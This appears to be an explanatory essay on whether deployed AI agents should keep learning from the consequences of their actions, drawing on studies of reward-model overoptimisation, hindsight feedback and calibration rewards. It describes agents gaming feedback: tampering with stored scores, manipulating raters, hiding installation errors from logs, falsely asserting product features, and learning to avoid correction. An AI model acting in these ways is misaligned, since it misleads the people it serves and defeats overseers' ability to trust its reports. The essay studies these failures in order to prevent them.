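# Does feedback from consequences improve or endanger the alignment of deployed agents?

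## Learning from consequences and learning from fixed feedback

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or placing orders. Developers shape its behaviour partly through feedback, which marks some actions as better than others. They can collect this feedback before release and then fix it, or they can let the agent keep learning from the consequences of its actions. Researchers disagree about which approach makes the agent better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what the people it serves want.

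Frozen feedback is a learning signal, or a model built from one, that developers fix before release and do not update with later outcomes. Consequence feedback is a learning signal that comes from what happened after the agent acted.

### The loop and its parts

Suppose an office hands its purchasing to an agent. Similar products already exist. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), the company's personal agents, called dots, can detect that a television now costs $300 less than its owner paid a few weeks ago, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the owner approves.

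When the office's agent receives a request for twenty desk chairs, its action is to compare suppliers and place an order. The result is that the chairs arrive and people sit on them. A week after delivery, the office manager fills in a one-question form with a satisfaction score from 1 to 10, which is the signal. In the update, a training program adjusts the agent so that orders of that kind become more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The next request starts the loop again.

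The update changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions and is usually a neural network. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, in this case the manager's score. People cannot score every trial action that training needs, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a response or action.

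*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of how language models can go on learning, describes the usual procedure, in which developers fit a reward model to human preferences between responses and then adjust the policy to raise the predicted reward. Proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for the second step, keeps each adjustment small. It takes the ratio of the new policy's probability of giving a response to the old policy's, and multiplies it by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response was than expected. For a better-than-expected response, the algorithm caps the ratio at 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making the response more than 20% likelier than it was under the old policy brings no further gain. Engineers call this whole stage of training "alignment", though a model can pass through it and still act against its users' wishes.

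The agent could learn from the manager's score in the same way. Both numbers are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want, and proxies are subject to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. More generally, optimising a measure weakens its link to what it used to track. This happens partly through selection. As long as nobody aims at the satisfaction score, it varies mostly because some chairs are better than others. An agent that searches for high scores will find whatever raises the score, so many of its top-ranked actions will have scores that overstate the quality of the purchase.

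Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an example from their work at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. A developer may reward a coding model for low complexity in the hope of getting readable programs, but the model can learn to split its code into artificially small functions, which improves only the complexity score.

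Calibration and corrigibility also matter when people decide how far to trust an agent. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the purchasing agent gives each of a hundred orders a 90% chance of arriving by Friday, about ninety should. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. An office must be able to stop an agent that favours a bad supplier, and an agent that learns from experience may learn either to accept such interruptions or to avoid them.

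### Prejudgement and grounded reward

The office could also train its agent before any chairs arrive, by having an experienced buyer mark each draft order good or bad. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the expert rates the action before it has had any effect. They argue that language models typically learn from such ratings and that this limits performance, because training never reinforces an effective strategy that the raters underrate.

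Their alternative is grounded reward, which is computed from signals in the environment. If a user asks an assistant to help improve their fitness, the reward function might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be their exam results.

Grounded signals can also come from people. Silver and Sutton mention a user who reports whether a cake tasted good, how tired a workout left them or how badly their head aches. These reports are subjective, but they measure an effect that the agent's action has already had, whereas an expert who approves the recipe or exercise plan is predicting its effect. Prejudgement and grounded reward therefore differ mostly in timing. An office manager prejudges an order for chairs by approving it, and provides a grounded reward by scoring the chairs a week after they arrive.

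Grounding removes the error in the rater's forecast, but the signal can still differ from the goal. A beta blocker lowers a patient's resting heart rate without making the patient fitter, and a pupil can pass a Spanish exam on drilled phrases and still be unable to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton's list of signals that could serve as rewards includes likes, visits, sales and profit as well as health metrics and exam results. All of these are grounded, but few people would want an assistant to pursue likes for their own sake.

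Silver and Sutton answer this by letting the reward function itself learn. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number. The user's expressed satisfaction would then adjust how the network selects and weighs signals such as heart rate or exam results. The agent would optimise those signals at the lower level, while the system optimised user feedback at the upper level. They expect this to let people correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error, though without any guarantee of perfect alignment. But user feedback then becomes the overall objective, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and satisfaction is a proxy, like heart rate and exam results.

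### Two separate questions

In Silver and Sutton's account of experience, agents both receive rewards grounded in outcomes and keep learning throughout their lives. An agent can have either feature without the other. For example, it can learn from outcomes during training and stop learning once it is released.

The office's supplier could train the agent on scores recorded a week after its orders in a dozen trial offices, ship it, and never update it again. That agent would have learned from consequences but would no longer be learning. Or the supplier could have a buyer mark every draft order before it goes out and let the agent adjust each night, in which case it would keep learning, but from prejudgement. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, shows that a lot of outcome-based learning can happen without any contact with users. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about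 a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

The arguments for learning from outcomes and for continued learning also differ. The ceiling on prejudgement is a reason to use outcomes as the signal, even for an agent that stops learning at release. The case for continued learning rests on what Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, which they explain in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can only hold rough approximations and has to keep tuning them to the part of the world it is in. Their argument doesn't establish what the agent should learn from.

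Product names can blur the distinction. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called "outcomes" in May. A developer writes a rubric for good work, a separate grader compares the agent's output with it, and the agent tries again if the output falls short. Anthropic reports gains of up to 10 points in task success. But the grader judges a document or a slide deck without any information about what happened after somebody used it.

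### From frozen to live agents

Released agents differ in how much of the loop still runs. At one end are models whose weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network, no longer change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each Claude model identifier names a single snapshot with fixed weights, and that an improved version gets a new identifier. Anthropic may still change the software around the model, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, which can cause small differences in behaviour.

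Many agents combine fixed weights with a memory, made up of notes that they write as they work and read in later sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that builds a new memory store from an existing one and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it finds across sessions. The old store stays intact, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. The process was still a research preview in November 2026. ChatGPT has a similar background process. The version described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, also revises entries as time passes, so that a trip to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

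A memory provides feedback from consequences only if it records results. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current, but not by whether earlier advice worked. Agents at the retailer Rakuten come closer to learning from consequences because they use memory to avoid repeating past mistakes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits this with a 97% cut in first-pass errors, though Anthropic is promoting its own product.

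Sutton does not accept that memory makes a model a continual learner. When his interviewer pointed out that assistants form memories about their users, he replied, "Their weights never change." But he and Silver define learning by trial and error more broadly in their paper, so that it includes an agent adapting within its context using feedback from the environment. The broader definition is more useful for questions of alignment. If the purchasing agent's notes record that a friendly message before the form raised the score, the agent can act on those notes without any change to its weights.

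Periodic retraining updates a model's weights using logged experience. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default. OpenAI may also train on saved memories if a user leaves the relevant setting on. Such logs contain both judgements of an answer, such as a thumbs-up given seconds later, and reports of its consequences, such as a complaint the next day that the code crashed.

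Cursor runs a faster loop, updating the weights of its coding model, Composer, from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Its engineers have also changed the reward function by hand after the model learned to exploit it. This puts Composer at the far end of the range, where the reward itself can be revised. Silver and Sutton's proposal would automate much of that revision.

According to the companies' own documentation, deployed agents in late 2026 usually have a fixed model and a memory, and the developer replaces the model from time to time with a newly trained one. Composer is an exception. OpenAI's dots run on its GPT-6 Astra model. According to the Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), they learn continually from feedback and come to know a user's preferences and standards of work. This kind of learning does not require new weights, since a memory can store it.

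### Four routes to a high score

The purchasing agent can raise its score in four ways, and arithmetic shows why a training program cannot distinguish them. Let q be how well the goods serve the office, on the ten-point scale. Let a be the points the agent gains by altering the score, i the points it gains by influencing the manager, and c the cost, in the same units, to people who don't fill in a form. The score is then S = q + a + i, while the purchase's worth to everyone it affects is W = q − c. The figures below are invented for illustration. An ordinary order has a quality of 6 and scores 6.

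| Route | q | a | i | c | Score S | Worth W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying better | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Altering the score | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Influencing the scorer | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Passing on costs | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Every route ends in a score of 8, so each gets the same reinforcement.

The office intended the agent to buy better. The agent checks measurements, reads reviews from people who have owned the chair for a year and avoids a supplier that delivered late last time.

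An agent can alter the score only if it has access to where the score is stored. An agent with write permission on the office's files could change a 6 to an 8 in the spreadsheet. If the system keeps only the latest reply, the agent could also resend the form whenever the first answer was low. Both are reward tampering, the form of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that produces its reward.

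An agent influences the scorer when it acts on the manager rather than the records. It might warn of a three-week delay that it does not expect, so that delivery after one week pleasantly surprises the manager, or it might send a flattering note an hour before the manager fills in the form. User manipulation means changing a person's beliefs, mood or preferences so that the person gives better feedback. The boundary is not always sharp. A message explaining how to adjust the backrest also raises the score, but it does so by making the chair more comfortable, which most people would consider good service.

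The agent can pass costs on to others even when the record is accurate and the manager is pleased for good reasons. It might get better chairs for the same price by letting the supplier leave the packaging for the cleaners to clear, or by accepting a short warranty that could leave next year's budget to cover repairs. Economists call such costs externalities. Asking the manager more carefully would not reveal them, because the manager does not bear them.

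The agent can learn all of this by trial and error, without planning a deception. If it sometimes sends a second form for unrelated reasons, and scores are higher when it does, the update makes second forms more common. The undesirable routes may also be easier to learn, since editing a cell takes one step and finding a better chair takes many.

Keeping the feedback or the agent fixed prevents some of these problems but not others. If the agent's weights and memory stay the same after release, altering a score in March has no effect on its behaviour in April, but a habit of altering scores learned in training would persist. If an expert buyer rates draft orders in advance, there is no score a week later for the agent to edit, but it can still learn to word its drafts to please the buyer. Neither the buyer's rating nor the later score includes the cleaners' extra hours.

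## Feedback fixed in advance, and what knowing the outcome repairs

A developer who freezes an agent's weights before release can test the same system that customers will use. If testers spend three months looking for dangerous behaviour, their findings still apply a year later, because the weights have not changed. An agent that learns from each day's results changes slightly every day. Freezing also prevents scores the agent receives after release from reinforcing the behaviour that earned them.

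### The case for freezing

Engineers depend on this stability. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which describes a way for released language models to update their own weights, gives "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such learning, ahead of computing time. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, integration tests, a review by a red team (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one particular set of weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the same difficulty for regulators who assess individual models. A model that was safe when assessed could later become unsafe, either because malicious users feed it poisoned data or because new learning accidentally erases its safety training.

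According to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), even benign updates can weaken alignment and cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark that measures this problem in self-driving. It starts from a deployed planner, the network that chooses a car's path, and fine-tunes it on new logs of real driving, one type of traffic situation at a time. It then tests the planner in closed loop, meaning in a simulation where each decision affects what happens next. No update method measurably improved on the deployed planner in the core tests, and every final version did worse than the deployed planner on a test panel more than ten times larger. Training on all the new situations together recovered much of the loss, which suggests that learning them in sequence caused a good part of it, but the result still did not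 beat the original.

Some engineers keep the weights fixed and let a store of experience grow instead. In the robotics system *Dejavu* (2025), a frozen controller retrieves examples from a growing bank of its own successful attempts. Its designers preferred this to live updates because a continuously updated model is "a moving target" whose behaviour depends on its whole history of learning. Enlarging the bank raised the robot's success rate, but it also loses some of the benefit of freezing the weights, because a test with a small bank does not cover what the robot will do with a large one.

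Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that freezing an agent's policy only postpones the problem. Demand and regulations change after release, owners revise their goals, and the agent's own actions alter its surroundings. They accept a fixed policy for a game such as checkers, which researchers have solved. But they think an agent that still receives a reward in a world too complex for it should keep learning from that reward. One of their examples is Lyft, whose ride-matching algorithm began learning from live outcomes in 2021. The change brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and improved pickup times. Lyft's team also wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments that switched between the old and new systems before the global rollout.

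Lyft's experience shows that live learning can work under careful testing. But revenue and pickup times are measures the company wanted to improve, so they provide little evidence of alignment with anyone else's interests. Freezing also has a weakness, since a frozen agent keeps any bad habits from its training, and much of that training usually relies on a reward model that is itself frozen.

### How a fixed reward model fails under optimisation

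Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a policy against a reward model of people's preferences. As training moves the policy away from the responses people compared, the reward model has to score responses unlike any it learned from.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a proxy for human judgement. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check the result against the gold model.

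The simpler of their two optimisation methods is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The researchers expressed this strength as a KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's responses have moved from the original policy's and is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand.

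If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows a simple law:

R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how fast true quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1. At d = 2 the true reward is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, and by d = 8 it is back to 1.6. At d = 10 it is zero, so people are no better off than with the original policy. The proxy's score would keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

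These coefficients are only for illustration. Because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion samples. With b = 0.25 the peak would come at d = 2, after about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks as the reward model grows, so larger reward models can be optimised further before the peak. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

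Reinforcement learning, their other method, follows a similar law, R(d) = d(a − b log d), with its own coefficients. The researchers also tried the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early.

The formula's two coefficients correspond to different kinds of error. The coefficient a reflects the noise that any selection for high scores picks up along with quality. If noise and quality vary equally, only half of each gain in the score is real. This noise slows the rise in true reward but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better among the examples that people compared, the reward model would learn to favour length, and the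 policy would keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward.

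Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons when the KL divergence may not exceed K. Apart from constants, the maximum gain is √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so a developer should let K grow only as fast as log M. Each doubling of the data then allows for about 0.7 nats of extra optimisation. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold range over which √log M rises by only about 40%. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy model. Plain log M did almost as well there, so the experiments are stronger evidence that growth is slow than that the exact formula is right.

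### What refreshing the reward model changes

Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. In iterated RLHF, developers instead collect new comparisons on the current policy's own responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. The new labels cover the responses the policy has recently learned to give more often, where the old reward model is least reliable.

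Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the true reward is b × d × log k higher than with one round. A second round adds 0.69bd, a third 0.41bd and a fourth 0.29bd. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. It also implies that new reward models don't reduce the ordinary noise that a reflects.

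Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared answers the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant.

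Their comparison of training recipes is relevant to agents that never stop learning. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained only on the newest ones, and policies that restarted from the original model each round did better than those that continued from the last round's weights. When a continuing policy overoptimised early on, fresh feedback did not correct it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that started each round part-way between the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily but did not catch up with those that restarted from the original model. The models were tiny by current standards, but the results suggest that a live agent which adjusts the same weights every night could carry an early mistake forward even if its feedback is up to date.

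The fresh labels in that experiment were still judgements of text. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, tested a similar idea with measured outcomes. They trained a language model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing a proposal requires a full training run, so they used as the reward a second, frozen language model's predictions of each proposal's benefit, based on records of past experiments. In one version, the predictor used the same 100 records throughout. In the other, the team paused at intervals to run the proposals the predictor rated highest and added the measured results to its records.

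Early in training, the predictor with fixed records ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By step 128 its accuracy had fallen to 37%, below chance, because training had steered the policy towards proposals that the predictor overrated. With refreshed records, accuracy was still 61%. One proposed change to the training of a model called NanoChat shows the difference. The predictor predicted a score between +0.7 and +1.25 for it, but its real score was −1.46. With fixed records, this change grew from 30% to 79% of the NanoChat proposals by step 64. In the version with refreshed records, the first refresh added the change's measured results, and its share fell to 8%.

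Which outcomes the team collected also mattered. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of using 200 real experiments and measured how much the resulting proposals improved the models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The average gain was 17.1 when they tested the top-rated proposals during training, 14.8 when they collected all 200 records in advance, and 10.8 when they tested randomly chosen proposals during training. Collecting results during training therefore did not help by itself. Real results were most useful when they corrected an overestimate that training was about to reinforce.

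The experiment supports using outcomes as a training signal, but it does not show that agents should keep learning after release, because a developer could collect outcomes this way and then freeze the policy. It also had an unusually clean measure of success, a model's error on held-out text, which a proposal could not improve merely by sounding convincing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when developers retrain an evaluator and a policy together without such a measure, the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

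### Rating advice after the result

Refreshing a reward model brings it closer to the raters' judgements, but the raters can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this error, because it treats the gold model's scores as true by definition. For example, someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and what the assistant said influences that guess.

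*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters an outcome before they give a rating. Exposing people to real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do after the conversation and what would follow.

The argument uses two estimates of the user's utility, or how well things turn out for the user after the conversation. The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given their current beliefs about the world. The conversation affects those beliefs, so an assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. The hindsight value is the utility predicted by a world model, a separate predictor of outcomes without access to the conversation. The assistant can affect this value only through what the user goes on to do.

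In a simple example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. One cheap set has an unlisted resolution and a 50% chance of being 8K. Ignoring prices, a suitable purchase counts as +1 and an unsuitable one as −1. If the chatbot admits the uncertainty, the customer's foresight value for buying the set is 0. If the chatbot asserts that the set is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure, the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and training on immediate ratings reinforces the false claim. The simulated purchase is still unsuitable half the time, whatever the chatbot asserted, so the hindsight value stays at 0. When scored on hindsight value, the chatbot does better by recommending a set that is certain to have 8K, which has a value of 1.

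Liang and colleagues tested the method in three kinds of consultancy: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation the user chooses among three options, such as three televisions or three Italian restaurants. Every option has a price and eight features, and the chatbot has a table listing them, with some marked unspecified. The user cannot see the features and has to ask. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature gives −1. Buying an option that has the feature gives the price of the cheapest such option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

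For each setting, the team generated 10,000 preference comparisons, using the language model Llama-3.1-70B as both the simulated user and the world model. They then fine-tuned small Llama models on ratings given either straight after the conversation or after the simulated outcome. In one marketplace experiment, immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings. Hindsight feedback still raised marketplace utility to 0.12 when the world model was the chatbot's own underlying model, which was less accurate.

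The effects went beyond shopping. Training only on marketplace conversations with hindsight feedback raised one model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50 (higher is better). With immediate feedback, the score was 0.43.

### The study with 200 people

The team then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

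| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing. Yet before users learned the result, its ratings were almost exactly as high as the hindsight chatbot's, so a company that tracked only end-of-chat ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight chatbot, which was more truthful. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight chatbot but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. This is direct evidence against assuming that a chatbot has served users well because they are pleased with it, which matters for any assistant that learns from immediate ratings.

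The participants were real, but a language model gave the feedback that trained the chatbots. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the outcomes were easy to simulate, because whether a television has 8K resolution follows from a table of features. Predicting whether a course will lead to a job, or whether medical advice will help, is much harder.

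Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed world model gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the model's errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. This holds for false claims about a given product, but the chatbot also influences which product the user chooses. If the world model overrates a product, training will reinforce recommending it. Lin and colleagues' predictor with fixed records failed in much the same way, although there was no one to persuade. A hindsight simulator that stays fixed through long training may also need regular correction from real outcomes.

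The study is also limited by its timing, because it took participants about five minutes and buyers learned the truth at once. Liang and colleagues prove that as the period of hindsight grows, a rater's choices approach those of someone who sees every consequence. The possible error shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where N is the number of time steps shown and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a rating after 30 days leaves out consequences that carry 73% of the total weight, and it takes about 300 days to bring that share below 5%. When a dishwasher breaks down in its second year, a rater with only a month of hindsight would have seen a satisfied customer.

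No direct replication appears to have come out by late 2026. A trial in which people lived with real purchases for several months would be a much harder test of the method.

### Results that never reach the rater

Buyers in the study learned only about the product they bought, and people who didn't buy anything got no further information. Advice that wrongly put someone off a good product would therefore have gone uncorrected.

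Liang and colleagues report a related failure in a chatbot trained with this partial kind of hindsight. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot presented A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought A and it met the requirement, so the outcome didn't reveal that B would have saved $180. Showing raters the full details of every option would expose the omission, but outside a simulation nobody can show a customer how each rejected choice would have turned out.

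*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a general theory of raters who see only part of what an agent did. In its main example, an agent installs software and a rater judges its work from a log. When an installation fails, the agent can redirect the error messages away from the log. A rater who sees no message cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. Unless the rater is suspicious enough, the clean log gets a better rating than one that shows the error, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

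Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the rater infers from what is visible. Training on ratings maximises G_obs, which can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the agent raises G_obs while increasing the average amount by which raters overestimate G. In overjustification, the agent accepts a lower G so that raters underestimate it less. For example, an agent overjustifies when it fills the log with details the reader doesn't want, just to prove that an installation worked.

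Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best according to the ratings, but not in truth, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is truly best but not rated best. They assume that each state of the world always looks the same to the rater. More feedback would not help, because they already assume unlimited comparisons.

A system can partly correct for the problem if it has information about what the rater saw and would infer from it. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this correction found the best policy three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. In the fourth case, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages,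 so how much people object to the suppression can't be inferred from their ratings of successful runs. The correction also requires an accurate account of each rater's beliefs, which is hard to obtain outside a toy example.

Hindsight helps raters judge an agent's hidden actions when the consequences reveal them. A user discovers a failed installation when they try to open the program. But if an agent reports that a backup succeeded when it is unreadable, the user may give the agent top ratings for years, until a disk fails. Some problems never reach the rater, such as the packaging that the purchasing agent's supplier leaves for the cleaners to clear away.

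*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tries to include some of these wider effects in training by simulating them. Its method uses a language model's knowledge of how events tend to unfold to project how society might change if people acted on a piece of advice. For advice on economic policy, the projection might cover employment and public sentiment. The projection then serves as feedback for retraining the model that gave the advice. In a proof of concept, this substantially improved alignment. But a policy takes months or years to affect employment, so until then the training has to rely on projections that nobody can check.

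## Scoring predictions against what happened

Many forecasts can be checked within days. Once a delivery arrives or a match ends, a program can compare an agent's forecast with the result, without anyone judging how convincing the forecast sounded. Over thousands of events, this comparison can teach an agent what to predict and how confident to be. This is probably the strongest technical argument for consequence feedback, because an agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can warn its user or ask before it acts.

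### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose the purchasing agent states a probability p that an order will arrive by Friday. Let y be 1 if the order arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's choice of p affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. If q is 0.7, forecasts of 0.7, 0.9 and 1 have expected scores of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if the true probability gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Developers negate the Brier score to use it as a reward.

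Most training of reasoning models uses a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, points out that this reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. If the agent matches the true odds by answering "yes, by Friday" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, it is right on 58% of orders (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if it always answers yes. Training therefore pushes it towards always answering yes, and its answers no longer show any doubt. Saying it doesn't know scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the model also learns to guess.

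Forecasts need more than good calibration to be useful. An agent that gives every order a 70% chance of arriving on time is perfectly calibrated if 70% do, but it cannot tell the office which orders to chase. Its Brier score is 0.21. If it correctly sorted the same orders into a group with a 90% chance and a group with a 40% chance, its score would improve to 0.15. Forecasters call this ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones resolution. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested whether learning from outcomes improves resolution, using claims about how computer programs would perform. Over twelve rounds of 1,920 claims each, refitting the forecasting model to the results cut the calibration part of its error by 40% and doubled its resolution.

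Proper scores differ in which mistakes they penalize most. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them as training rewards and notes that the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive than the Brier score at low probabilities, which matters for rare dangers. On average, the Brier score penalizes understating a 1% risk as 0.1% and calling a 50% chance 50.9% equally, while the logarithmic score penalizes the first mistake about 87 times as much as the second. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so *Future-as-Label* (2026), which used this score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on real outcomes, kept forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

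### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence c. Its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

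Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model could answer "banana" to every question with zero confidence and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one brings this problem back, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can arise on practical datasets and gives conditions that prevent it.

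Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

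| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

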